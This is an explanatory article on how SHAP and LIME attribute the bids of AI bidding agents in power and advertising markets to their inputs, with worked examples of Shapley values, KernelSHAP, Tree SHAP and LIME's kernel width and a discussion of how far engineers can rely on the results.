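# SHAP and LIME explanations of an AI agent's bids, and how far engineers can rely on them

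## Bidding agents, explanations and what engineers ask of them

SHAP and LIME are two methods for explaining a single output of a trained machine-learning model. Without altering the model, both measure how the output changes when the inputs change, and give each input a number for its contribution to the result. Researchers have applied them to bids, such as the price at which a power station offers its electricity or the sum an advertiser offers for a space on a web page. A bidding agent is a program that observes a market situation and produces such a bid.

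Automated systems executed 70 percent of the volume traded on EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, in 2024, up from 44 percent in 2020, according to ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), a bulletin from the EU agency for energy regulators. EU law requires firms that trade energy by algorithm to test and monitor their systems and to have controls against erroneous orders, and a national regulator may ask them to describe their strategies and trading parameters. An algorithm that learned its rule from data is harder to describe than one that follows a written rule, and explanation methods are meant to help with this.

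### From inputs to a bid

In each round, a bidding agent observes some numbers, called its inputs or features. A rule called its policy turns them into a bid. The market then accepts or rejects the bid at some price, and the agent receives a reward, usually a measure of profit.

The power plant in ASSUME's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Tutorial*, a worked example for an electricity-market simulator, observes forecasts of demand and price, recent prices, its own previous output and its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour). It puts out two prices, one for the minimum power it has to run and one for the power it can turn up or down. An advertising agent has a simpler life. Chen (2023), in *From Kernel to Permutation Estimator*, a master's thesis on explaining such agents, writes its reward as

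U = W(V − P),

where W is 1 if the agent wins the auction and 0 if it loses, V is what the advertisement is worth to it and P is the price it pays. Winning a slot worth 10 cents for 7 cents earns 3 cents; losing earns nothing.

The reward depends on the auction's rules. The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but pays its own bid in the former and the second-highest bid in the latter. In a uniform-price auction, common in wholesale electricity, every successful seller receives the same price per unit, typically that of the highest accepted offer. In the earlier example of a slot worth 10 cents, a bid of 10 is the best the agent can do in a second-price auction, on the textbook assumptions. In a first-price auction the same bid guarantees zero profit, so the agent should bid less. A bid of 7 may therefore be sensible or too low depending on a rule that, as Chen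 notes, bidders often do not know. The rule shapes the policy during training but is not one of its inputs, so a method that divides the bid among the inputs cannot attribute any of the bid to the rule.

Sometimes the agent's output is not the bid itself. According to *LBM* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), current systems on advertising platforms mostly adjust a few bidding parameters at intervals of, for example, 30 minutes, and a formula applies them to every auction in between. In the simplest version the bid is λ × v, where v is the estimated value of the slot and λ is the multiplier that the agent controls. An explanation of the agent then covers only λ. If the bid was odd because v was wrong, the fault is in another model. Electricity markets have the opposite complication, because a real bid there is a whole staircase of prices and quantities. Many simulated bidders offer something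 much less expressive, according to *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026), which presents a method for producing the full staircase. SHAP and LIME explain one number at a time, so each step needs its own explanation.

Most of the agents discussed here use reinforcement learning. The agent tries bids, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards bids that earned more in similar situations. It has to learn which inputs matter and by how much, and it stores what it learns in the weights of a neural network. An engineer can read every weight and still not know why the agent made a particular bid. Training for reward also doesn't ensure that the policy resembles a trader's reasoning. Li and colleagues report that learned advertising bidders occasionally raise their bidding parameters when the cost per action (what the advertiser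 pays for each sale or sign-up) is already far over its limit, which a person bidding by hand would be unlikely to do.

### Forecast, bid and profit

Suppose a power plant with a marginal cost of €50 per megawatt-hour earned nothing at six o'clock yesterday evening. A forecasting model had predicted a price of €80, and the bidding agent, given that forecast, offered at €75. The market cleared at €60, so the plant stood idle and missed a margin of €10 on every megawatt-hour. If the operator asks why, the question could be about why the forecast was €80, why the bid was €75, or why the profit was zero.

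An explanation of a bid might correctly show that a high price forecast raised it, but that doesn't explain the forecast. Explaining the forecast requires applying the method to the forecasting model, as *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI* (2025) does (XAI is short for explainable AI). An explanation of the bid covers even less of what determines profit, which also depends on demand, rivals' offers and sometimes the agent's own effect on the price. In ASSUME's tutorial, the learning plant has a capacity of 5,000 megawatts, five times that of a typical plant, and for the first nine hours of the day it raises the market price from below €50 to almost €100. The tutorial applies SHAP to the network that sets the bid prices, which does not include the market's response.

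SHAP and LIME are normally applied to the forecast or the bid rather than to profit, because both methods need to run a model many times on altered inputs. This is easy with a saved forecaster or policy, but profit depends on a market that ran only once. An analyst can build a model of profit and explain that instead, though the explanation will be of the analyst's model, including its assumptions about rivals.

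Firms and regulators already make these distinctions. The Dutch regulator ACM's *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024) separates signal generators, which supply forecasts or advice, from trading algorithms, which decide whether to submit an order. According to ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024), signal generators fall outside the EU's duty to notify algorithmic trading because a human trader still has to check the suggestion and act on it. The firms in ACM's study test whether an algorithm behaves as expected separately from whether it makes money in simulation, and an agent can pass either test while failing the other.

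### What an explanation can be

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that doesn't require changing the model. For example, an engineer can produce one by loading yesterday's inputs into the saved policy and running SHAP on the €75 offer.

SHAP gives each input a number, called an attribution, for its contribution to a particular output. If the agent's average bid is €50, the attributions for the €75 offer might be +18 for the price forecast, +9 for the marginal cost and −2 for the plant's previous output, which add up to the €25 difference. SHAP calculates each number by averaging the input's effect over the orders in which inputs can be added to the calculation. LIME fits a simple formula to the agent's bids in cases close to this one and reports the formula's weights, so its numbers do not in general mean the same thing as SHAP's.

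Both of those are local explanations, since they concern one bid. A global explanation describes the policy over many bids. *The Bidding Games* (2025), a study of an agent that bids in auctions on the Polygon blockchain, includes both kinds. It plots SHAP values across 1,000 test auctions, and separately for one high bid and one low bid. Engineers may want something in between. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which applies SHAP to a learned controller for industrial air compressors, adds a level that plots an input's attribution against its value, to show, for instance, whether the effect levels off. Global results are a poor guide to unusual bids. A flag for plant outages could rank near the bottom globally because outages are rare, and still account for nearly all of the one bid that somebody is worried about.

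Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and it is easily confused with how convincing the explanation sounds. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working test based on prediction, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. Suppose the explanation attributes the €75 offer mostly to the price forecast. The engineer lowers the forecast by €20, keeps everything else the same and runs the agent again. If the bid stays at €75, either the explanation or the engineer's reading of it is wrong.

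Stability is how little an explanation changes under a new random seed, a new setting or a negligible change of input. If LIME ranks the demand forecast first on one run and the marginal cost first on the next, for the same bid from the same agent, the difference comes from LIME and the engineer learns little about the agent. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness, because a method that always named the price forecast, regardless of what drove the bid, would be perfectly stable. A change in the explanation can also be correct. If the policy jumps when the forecast crosses €79, explanations on either side of that point ought to differ.

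### When the agent writes its own reasons

Some newer bidders contain a large language model that gives reasons in plain English. In *RTBAgent*, an advertising system by Cai, Liang and colleagues (2025), a click-prediction model estimates the value of each slot and a conventional formula proposes a multiplier. The language model then picks an adjustment between −0.5 and 0.5 and writes down why. An adjustment of 0.15 raises the bid 15 percent above the formula's. The written reason covers only this adjustment and does not assign each input a share of the bid, so it is not an attribution. It may also be inaccurate. The prompt includes the statement that raising the bid may improve visibility and click volume, and in the paper's sample case the written reason is that past increases did so. The text alone does not show whether this came from the data or the prompt. Ten advertising experts rated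 the decisions and reasons, and 97 percent of the ratings were positive, from which Cai and colleagues conclude that the output is convincing. They are probably right, but it would take a separate test to show whether the reasons describe how the model chose the adjustment. In LBM, a later system by Li and colleagues, one language model writes out its reasoning, and a second, smaller one uses that text and the current market figures to produce an adjustment. The reasoning is therefore an input to the bid, but the second model may or may not follow it.

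Tests of this kind exist for other tasks. Mayne and colleagues took 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Other models then had to predict the first model's answer on the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

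Going from 70 to 79 percent, for example, would score 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. The models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations carry information. They also carry more than explanations written by other, stronger models. But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were so bad that every predictor got the second case wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations also help human readers, by an amount that depends on how the test cases are built.

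The wording of the request also affects the explanations. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit a text just enough to flip their own verdict on it. Telling the models to identify the key evidence first made their edits closer to what a human would pick out, but less likely to flip the verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision itself, so an agent asked to explain its bids may bid differently from one that is not. None of these experiments involved bids, and a firm that wants to rely on an agent's written reasons would have to repeat them on its own agent.

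### Five questions about one odd bid

A gas plant with a marginal cost of €45 might offer its flexible power at €95 for an hour with a price forecast of €50. The engineer on duty will probably want to know some or all of the following.

1. Which inputs moved the bid? This is the question that an attribution answers by construction, if it is faithful.
2. What would have changed it? The direct way to find out is a counterfactual run: change one or more inputs, run the agent again and see what it bids. That requires the saved policy and the inputs exactly as the agent saw them at the time.
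3. Is the software or the data faulty? A stale price feed or a cost in the wrong currency can produce a strange bid from a policy that is working perfectly. An attribution may draw attention to the input concerned, but it takes the value as given, and somebody has to check that value against the source.
4. Will it happen again? One explained bid says little about this. The engineer needs to know how wide a range of conditions leads to the same behaviour, and ACM's interviews suggest why that is hard: machine-learning algorithms may respond differently in situations that look alike.
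5. Was it a good bid? €95 looks absurd next to a forecast of €50, yet it could be right for a plant large enough to move the price. The answer depends on profit, and so on rivals and market rules that the policy may never observe.

The evidence on SHAP and LIME in the following sections has to be judged against all five questions. A method can do well on the first without helping an engineer decide whether to switch the agent off.

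## One bid explained by hand with Shapley values

SHAP takes its arithmetic from the problem of dividing money that several people earned together, when each person's contribution depends on who else takes part. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953, and it has since become a central concept of cooperative game theory, according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*. If the people join one at a time, the total rises by some amount as each one joins. A person's Shapley value is the average of their amounts over every order in which the people could have joined.

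In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which treats a model's inputs as the people and its output as the money. They cite three earlier methods that already did something similar. They added a common framework, a proof that only Shapley values have a certain set of properties, and a faster way to estimate those values.

### A bidding rule with three inputs

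Take an invented power plant whose rule has three inputs: its marginal cost c, a price forecast p and a scarcity flag s, which is 1 when supply looks short and 0 otherwise. The rule is

bid = c + 0.5 × max(0, p − c) × s.

In ordinary hours the plant offers its power at cost. In scarce hours, if the forecast is above cost, it adds half the difference. Because we know the rule, we can check the explanation against it.

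This evening the cost is €40, the forecast is €100 and the flag is on, so the plant bids €70. SHAP compares this bid with a reference, here a quiet hour with a cost of €30, a forecast of €50 and the flag off, when the plant bids €30. It then divides the €40 difference between the two bids among the three inputs.

The Shapley method runs the bidding rule on mixtures of this evening's values and the reference values. In each mixture, the inputs that take this evening's values are called a coalition, and the rest keep their reference values. Three inputs make eight coalitions.

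| Inputs with this evening's value | c | p | s | Bid (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| c | 40 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| p | 30 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| s | 30 | 50 | 1 | 40 |
| c and p | 40 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| c and s | 40 | 50 | 1 | 45 |
| p and s | 30 | 100 | 1 | 65 |
| all three | 40 | 100 | 1 | 70 |

The high forecast alone doesn't change the bid, because the rule doesn't use p while the flag is off. Once the flag is on, the same forecast adds €25. The forecast's contribution therefore depends on whether it is added before or after the flag, and there are six possible orders for adding the inputs.

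| Order of joining | Added by c | Added by p | Added by s |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, p, s | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| c, s, p | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| p, c, s | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| p, s, c | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| s, c, p | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| s, p, c | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| **Average** | **7.5** | **12.5** | **20** |

The averages are the SHAP attributions, or shares: €7.50 for the marginal cost, €12.50 for the price forecast and €20 for scarcity.

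The usual formula gives the same numbers without listing the orders. If v(S) is the bid for coalition S, and there are n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three inputs that fraction is 1/3 if i joins first, 1/6 for each of the two ways of joining second, and 1/3 if it joins last. For the price forecast this gives 0/3 + 0/6 + 25/6 + 25/3 = 12.5.

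### What the formula guarantees

Shapley started from properties that a fair division ought to have and proved that only one division has them all. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) list four such properties in *Shapley Values*. The easiest to check is efficiency, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It means that the shares sum to the output minus the reference output. Here 7.5 + 12.5 + 20 = 40, and 70 − 30 = 40. The two results must match because every order starts at €30 and ends at €70.

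An input that changes nothing in any coalition gets a share of zero. If the plant also logged the temperature and the rule never used it, the temperature's share would be 0. This depends on how the method fills in absent inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that a version that infers them from the inputs present can give a share to an unused input that is correlated with a used one. Symmetry requires that two inputs get equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition.

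The fourth property, linearity, means that if a bid is the sum of two parts, one can explain each part separately and add up the shares. The plant's bid is a cost plus a markup. The input c has a share of +€10 in the cost part and a share of −€2.50 in the markup part, where a higher cost narrows the gap to the forecast. Its total share is therefore €7.50. With other numbers the two effects could cancel almost completely, and an input that mattered a lot would have a share near zero.

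Lundberg and Lee emphasise a different property, consistency. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every coalition, that input's share must not fall. For example, raising the 0.5 in the rule to 0.6 increases the flag's effect, and its share rises from €20 to €24. Lundberg and Lee show that any method other than Shapley values that gives each input one number must break either consistency or local accuracy. They draw on a result by H. P. Young, whose *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982) contained an early version of the argument.

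The proof takes the coalition bids as given. It does not establish which reference to use or that an engineer will read the shares correctly.

### A share is not the effect of a change

Without the scarcity flag, the plant would have bid €40, not the €50 that subtracting the flag's €20 share would give. Switching the flag off cuts the bid by €30 because the high forecast then has no effect either. The flag's share is smaller because it is an average over the orders in which the inputs can be added, and the flag adds only €10 when it comes before the forecast.

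| Input | Bid falls by, if only this input returns to its reference value | Share | Bid rises by, if only this input leaves its reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| p | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| s | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 20 |

An engineer could reproduce the effects in each outer column by running the agent, but neither column adds up to the €40 difference. The shares do, although no single run of the agent corresponds to them. In this example each share is exactly halfway between the two effects, which is not true of every rule.

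A share also doesn't measure how much the bid rises for each extra euro in an input. The forecast is €50 above its reference value and has a share of €12.50, which works out to 25 cents per euro, but this evening each extra euro in the forecast raises the bid by 50 cents.

Even the sign of a Shapley value can mislead. Lundberg and Lee use an invented sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1, the average of +5 when it is counted first and −3 when it is counted second. Yet curing the fever would raise the score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide up this score, the most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods compared. Shapley values may well match people's sense of fair credit, but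 an engineer deciding whether to override an input needs a counterfactual run.

### Why this bid rather than those?

The plant, the rule and the €70 bid now stay the same, and only the reference changes. The quiet hour becomes scarce (s = 1), with the cost and forecast still at €30 and €50. This raises the reference bid to €40, which leaves €30 to explain. The shares become €5 for the cost, €25 for the forecast and nothing for scarcity.

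Both explanations are correct. The first compares the plant's €70 bid with its bid in an ordinary hour, and scarcity accounts for the largest part of the difference. The second compares the €70 bid with the bid in another scarce hour, so scarcity accounts for none of the difference. SHAP always explains a bid relative to a reference, so a zero share can mean that the agent never uses the input, or only that the input has the same value in both situations.

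A row of zeros is a common reference and often a poor one, because zero may not mean "absent" or "normal". For a power plant, a marginal cost of zero would mean free fuel. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem using a linear model that takes a person's sex as an input. Being male has a share of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if it is coded as 1, though the model and the person are the same.

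In practice, analysts usually replace the single reference with background data, a set of reference cases such as the past month's observations. To calculate the bid for a coalition, SHAP holds the coalition's inputs at this evening's values, fills in the others from each background case in turn, runs the agent each time and averages the bids:

v(S) = (1/B) × Σ f(this evening's values for S, case b's values for the rest),

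where f is the agent and the sum runs over the B background cases. The reference output is then the agent's average bid over the background.

As Chen and colleagues note, the resulting shares are the average of the shares for each background case used alone. For the invented plant, if 90 of 100 background hours match the ordinary reference and 10 match the scarce one, the average bid is €31. The flag's share is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0, or €18, the forecast's is €13.75 and the cost's is €7.25. If half the hours were scarce, the flag's share would drop to €10. An engineer who refreshes the background data after a winter with many scarce hours should therefore expect the flag's share to shrink, even if the agent hasn't changed.

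The choice of comparison hours should depend on the question. An engineer who wants to know why this evening's bid was so much higher than usual can compare it with a broad sample of hours, but one who suspects it was high even for a scarce evening should compare it with other scarce evenings. Chen and colleagues give a medical example, in which comparing an older man only with other older men explains his risk relative to that group.

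The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems, and a single reference or a summary made by clustering for larger ones. A summary can contain values that the agent never observes, such as the flag of 0.5 that results from averaging a scarce hour and an ordinary one. The invented rule handles that value sensibly, but a neural network might not.

The method also works whatever v measures. For instance, *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) fills in missing inputs the same way but divides up the value of a battery's trading decision instead of the forecast behind it.

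### KernelSHAP

Eight coalitions are easy to calculate by hand, but the number doubles with every extra input. The power plant in ASSUME's tutorial has 38 inputs, which makes about 275 billion coalitions, each averaged over the background data. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2022) note in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that exact calculation is generally NP-hard, which means that no known fast method works for every model. Software therefore estimates the shares from a sample or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

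KernelSHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the formula

bid ≈ reference bid + the shares of the inputs in the coalition

that best fits the coalition bids. "Best" means the smallest sum of squared errors, with each coalition weighted by

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and the full coalition the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the fit must pass exactly through the reference bid and the actual bid. With these weights the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) traces the link between Shapley values and least squares to work by Charnes and others in 1988.

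For the invented plant, all six coalitions in between have a weight of 1/3, and it is possible to do the regression by hand:

1. The three shares must sum to 40.
2. The coalition with only the marginal cost is €10 above the reference bid, which suggests a share of 10 for c.
3. The coalition with everything except the marginal cost is €35 above it. That leaves 5 of the 40 for c.
4. The two results have equal weight, so the best fit is the midpoint, 7.5.

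For the forecast, the same steps give 0 and 25, so its exact share is the average, 12.5. For the flag, they give 10 and 30, so its exact share is 20.

The fitted formula approximates the rule poorly. For the coalition of cost and scarcity, it predicts 30 + 7.5 + 20 = €57.50, while the rule bids €45. KernelSHAP uses the regression to calculate an average, so the result is not a reliable way to predict what the agent would bid if one or two inputs changed.

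With more inputs, the weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. For 38 inputs, the 38 coalitions of a single input have a combined weight of 1, while the 35 billion coalitions of 19 inputs have a combined weight of about 0.1. KernelSHAP runs the agent on a sample of coalitions and solves the regression for that sample. One method, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes, draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and then counts every draw equally. The package's default is 2n + 2,048 coalitions for n inputs, or 2,124 for the plant with 38 inputs.

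The estimates become much more accurate if the sampler, whenever it draws a coalition, also takes its complement, which contains the inputs that the coalition left out. *PolySHAP* (2026) reports that no other refinement of KernelSHAP's sampling has improved accuracy as much. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between coalitions and their complements. In the invented example, the coalition of cost and scarcity bids €45 and its complement, the forecast alone, bids €30. If both bids were €100 higher, all three shares would stay the same. Sampling in pairs removes this shared amount, which would otherwise add noise.

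Since version 0.47.0, the package's KernelSHAP keeps only ten inputs per explanation by default. For an agent with 38 inputs, at least 28 will then show a share of zero, even if the agent uses them.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling follows the original definition more closely. It puts the inputs in a random order, switches them one by one from their background values to their actual values, and records how much the bid changes at each step. It then repeats this in reverse order and averages the two results for each input.

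For the invented plant, the order c, p, s gives 10 for the cost, 0 for the forecast and 30 for the flag. The reverse order gives 5, 25 and 10. The averages are 7.5, 12.5 and 20, which are the exact shares. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that averaging any order with its reverse gives the exact shares if the inputs interact at most in pairs. That condition holds here as long as the forecast is above the cost, because the rule then equals c + 0.5ps − 0.5cs, and no term contains more than two inputs.

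This no longer holds if the forecast in the original reference hour is €35 instead of €50. In the coalition of cost and scarcity, the forecast is then below the cost of €40, so the markup stops at zero and all three inputs interact. The result therefore depends on which order the software draws.

| Order drawn, with its reverse | c | p | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, p, s | 7.50 | 16.25 | 16.25 |
| c, s, p | 7.50 | 15.00 | 17.50 |
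| p, c, s | 8.75 | 15.00 | 16.25 |
| Exact shares | 7.92 | 15.42 | 16.67 |

The forecast and the flag tie for first place with the first order, but the flag is clearly ahead with the second. Every row must sum to 40, so an engineer can't detect the error by checking the total. KernelSHAP's estimates also sum to the correct total, however small the sample.

The remedy is to average over more orders. The documentation of SHAP's permutation explainer gives a default of ten orders in its older interface. Each order takes 2 × (n + 1) evaluations, where n is the number of inputs, and each evaluation uses the whole background set. With 38 inputs, ten orders take 780 evaluations.

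### Tree SHAP

If the model consists of decision trees, we don't need to sample coalitions. Suppose a simple tree replaces the rule. If the flag is off, it bids €30. If the flag is on, it bids €40 when the forecast is €80 or less and €70 when the forecast is higher. This evening's inputs lead to the €70 leaf, and the original reference hour's inputs lead to the €30 leaf.

Tree SHAP explains each leaf separately and adds up the results. A coalition reaches the €70 leaf only if it contains both the flag and the forecast, so they split that leaf's value equally and get €35 each. A coalition reaches the €40 leaf if it contains the flag but not the forecast, which gives +€20 to the flag and −€20 to the forecast. It reaches the €30 leaf only without the flag, which gives the flag −€30. The flag's total share is €25 and the forecast's is €15. Since each leaf involves only the inputs on the path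 to it, the calculation is fast even when the model has many inputs. If the model has hundreds of trees, the software can add up the shares from each tree because Shapley values are linear.

Tree SHAP has two versions, which can give different explanations of the same bid. Suppose the tree's training data contain 100 hours, ten of them scarce, and the forecast was above €80 in five of the scarce hours and in no others. The average bid is €32.50. The explanation depends on what the tree is assumed to bid when the scarcity flag is known to be on and the forecast is missing.

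The interventional version fills in the forecast from all 100 hours. Only 5 percent of those forecasts are above €80, so the expected bid is €41.50. The path-dependent version uses only the hours in the tree's scarce branch. Half of them had a forecast above €80, so the expected bid is €55. The interventional shares are €22.50 for the flag and €15 for the forecast, and the path-dependent shares are €29.25 and €8.25. Both pairs sum to €37.50, the difference between the €70 bid and the average bid.

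Both results are calculated correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods of this family are all meant to give a Shapley division of the output but differ in the v they divide. According to Chen and colleagues, the interventional version of Tree SHAP is exact for its background data, while the path-dependent version approximates an average that accounts for correlations. An engineer comparing two Tree SHAP reports should first check that both used the same version. Tree SHAP does not work on neural-network policies, though it may suit a forecasting model that supplies one of their inputs.

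### Where chance comes in

KernelSHAP draws random coalitions and permutation sampling draws random orders, so two runs on the same bid can give different shares. More samples reduce this variation, but slowly. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that KernelSHAP's typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many coalitions. They tested this on a function of four inputs, repeating each of several sample sizes 1,000 times, and the errors matched their formula from 256 draws upwards. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, paired KernelSHAP was the most accurate estimator for models with 10 and 79 inputs. With 280 inputs, it was less accurate than methods that use more of their runs on the inputs whose effects vary most.

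*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that no sampling error remains once the software has evaluated every coalition, which is feasible for an agent with few inputs. KernelSHAP's default of 2n + 2,048 samples, where n is the number of inputs, is enough to cover every coalition for up to eleven inputs. The sampler has to avoid repeats, because one that can draw the same coalition twice may still miss others.

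Fixing the random seed makes the numbers repeatable, which is useful for an audit, but they may still be wrong. A plain KernelSHAP run also doesn't show how large its error is. *Verified SHAP* (2026) addresses this for neural networks by calculating guaranteed upper and lower bounds for each share, but this takes much longer than an ordinary estimate and can run out of memory or time. A faster check is to repeat the explanation with several seeds and see whether the ranking of the inputs stays the same. Chen's thesis on advertising bidders compares both estimators with exact values.

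The choice of background cases can also make the explanation vary by chance. If the software picks 100 hours at random from a year of data, another draw may contain more scarce hours, and the flag's share will then fall for the reason worked out above. Sampling more coalitions doesn't remove this variation, and neither does using Tree SHAP, which is deterministic only once the background is fixed. To compare today's explanation with last month's, an engineer needs to save the background cases along with the policy and the inputs.

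## The same bid explained with LIME, and why explanations change

LIME estimates how a bid responds when the inputs move away from their actual values, so unlike SHAP, it doesn't need a reference to compare the bid with. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any model from its outputs alone. A complicated rule can be almost straight near one case, so a straight line may describe it well there even if no line describes the whole rule.

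### The algorithm

To explain one bid, LIME takes five steps:

1. It makes up several thousand cases by altering the inputs.
2. It runs the agent on each of them and records the bids.
3. It gives each made-up case a weight, which is smaller the further the case is from the real one.
4. It fits a linear formula to the bids, in which cases with large weights count for more.
5. It reports the coefficients of the formula.

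Formally, LIME searches a family of simple models for the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]².

Here f is the agent, z is a made-up case and z′ is a simplified version of it, such as a 1 or a 0 for whether the price forecast is still in the same range. Ω penalises complexity. In the original paper it sets a maximum number of inputs that the formula may use. The weight π comes from a function called the kernel,

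π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²),

where D is the distance between z and the real case, and σ is the kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. KernelSHAP, whose weights follow from a fixed formula, has no such setting.

Most people who use LIME rely on the Python package lime. Its documentation gives these defaults for tables of data.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Made-up cases | 5,000 |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of inputs) |
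| Inputs in the explanation | at most 10 |
| Numerical inputs | sorted into four bins (quartiles) |
| Centre of the samples, if binning is off | the average of the training data |
| Regression | ridge, which slightly penalises large coefficients |
| Random seed | not fixed |

For a plant with 38 inputs, LIME's report will leave out at least 28. The package measures distances in standard deviations of the training data, or in bins if binning is on. Its kernel uses 2σ² where the paper uses σ².

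### The €70 bid again

This evening the invented plant has a marginal cost of €40 and a price forecast of €100, and its scarcity flag is on, so it bids €70. As long as the flag stays on and the forecast is above the cost, its rule simplifies to

bid = 0.5c + 0.5p.

If the flag is on in every sample, the samples all lie exactly on this line and LIME finds two slopes of 0.5. An engineer can confirm the second slope by running the agent with a forecast of €101, which gives a bid of €70.50.

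SHAP gave the same two inputs shares of €7.50 and €12.50. These shares differ from the slopes because SHAP also counts each input's distance from its reference value and averages over coalitions in which the flag is off. Neither method is wrong. The slopes describe how the bid would change if the inputs moved from their current values, while the shares divide the €40 difference between this bid and the reference bid. An engineer who suspects that the fuel cost is €5 too high needs the slope, which puts the effect on the bid at €2.50.

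The two equal slopes depend on keeping the flag on, which the package doesn't do by default. It draws yes-or-no inputs at the rate at which they occur in the training data. If 10 percent of the training hours were scarce, 90 percent of the samples have the flag off, and in those the plant simply bids its cost. With three inputs and the default kernel width, a sample loses only a quarter of its weight for having the wrong flag, so the scarce samples carry just 13 percent of the total weight. The fitted slopes are then mixtures of the two situations:

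- marginal cost: 0.13 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.935
- price forecast: 0.13 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0 = 0.065

(This assumes that binning is off and that the forecast stays above the cost in every sample.) The engineer would conclude that the forecast hardly matters, although this evening it matters as much as the cost. A wrapper that always feeds the agent s = 1 restores the equal slopes.

### How large a neighbourhood

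Suppose another plant bids most when the forecast is €80, and less as the forecast moves away from €80 in either direction:

bid = 60 − 0.5 × |p − 80|.

At a forecast of €90, the agent bids €55, and each extra euro in the forecast lowers the bid by 50 cents. If LIME uses three equally weighted samples at €85, €90 and €95, the bids are €57.50, €55 and €52.50, and the fitted line has the correct slope of −0.5.

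With five equally weighted samples at €10, €30, €50, €70 and €90, the bids are €25, €35, €45, €55 and €55, and the best line through them has a slope of +0.4. This slope describes the rule fairly over the whole range, but it has the wrong sign for explaining the bid at €90. The usual measure of fit, R², doesn't reveal the problem. It is 0.94, which means the line accounts for 94 percent of the variation in the five bids.

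Weighting by distance may not help either. With a very narrow kernel, only the two nearest samples, at €70 and €90, still count. Both have a bid of €55, so the slope is 0. LIME can find the correct slope only if enough samples are close to the case.

By default, LIME's samples often aren't concentrated near the forecast being explained. Suppose binning is off and forecasts in the training data average €50, with a standard deviation of €20. The package draws its samples around €50. For an agent with one input, the kernel width is 0.75 standard deviations, or €15, and the weighted samples centre on about €76. Most of them are on the wrong side of the peak at €80, and the slope comes out at +0.14. If the agent also observes 37 inputs that the rule ignores, the default width grows to 4.6 standard deviations, or about €92. The weighted samples then centre on €52 and the slope rises to +0.43, even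 though the rule is the same.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, conclude that the default width is too large to be truly local. They compared LIME's fitted line with the model's outputs near each case. For a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that classifies wines from 13 inputs, the typical error was 0.04 at a width of 0.1 and 0.38 at the default width. The outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.38 makes the line nearly useless as a description of the model.

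### Bins

With binning on, the package sorts each numerical input into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. It then replaces each input with a 1 if the sample falls into the same bin as the real case, or a 0 if it doesn't, and fits the line to those values. An entry in the report might read "forecast between €95 and €120: +8.33". This is easier to read than a slope, but it gives the estimated effect of the forecast being in that range, not the effect of each extra euro.

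Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what these coefficients converge to with many samples. For a linear rule, each coefficient is

slope × (average value in the case's own bin − average of the other bins' averages).

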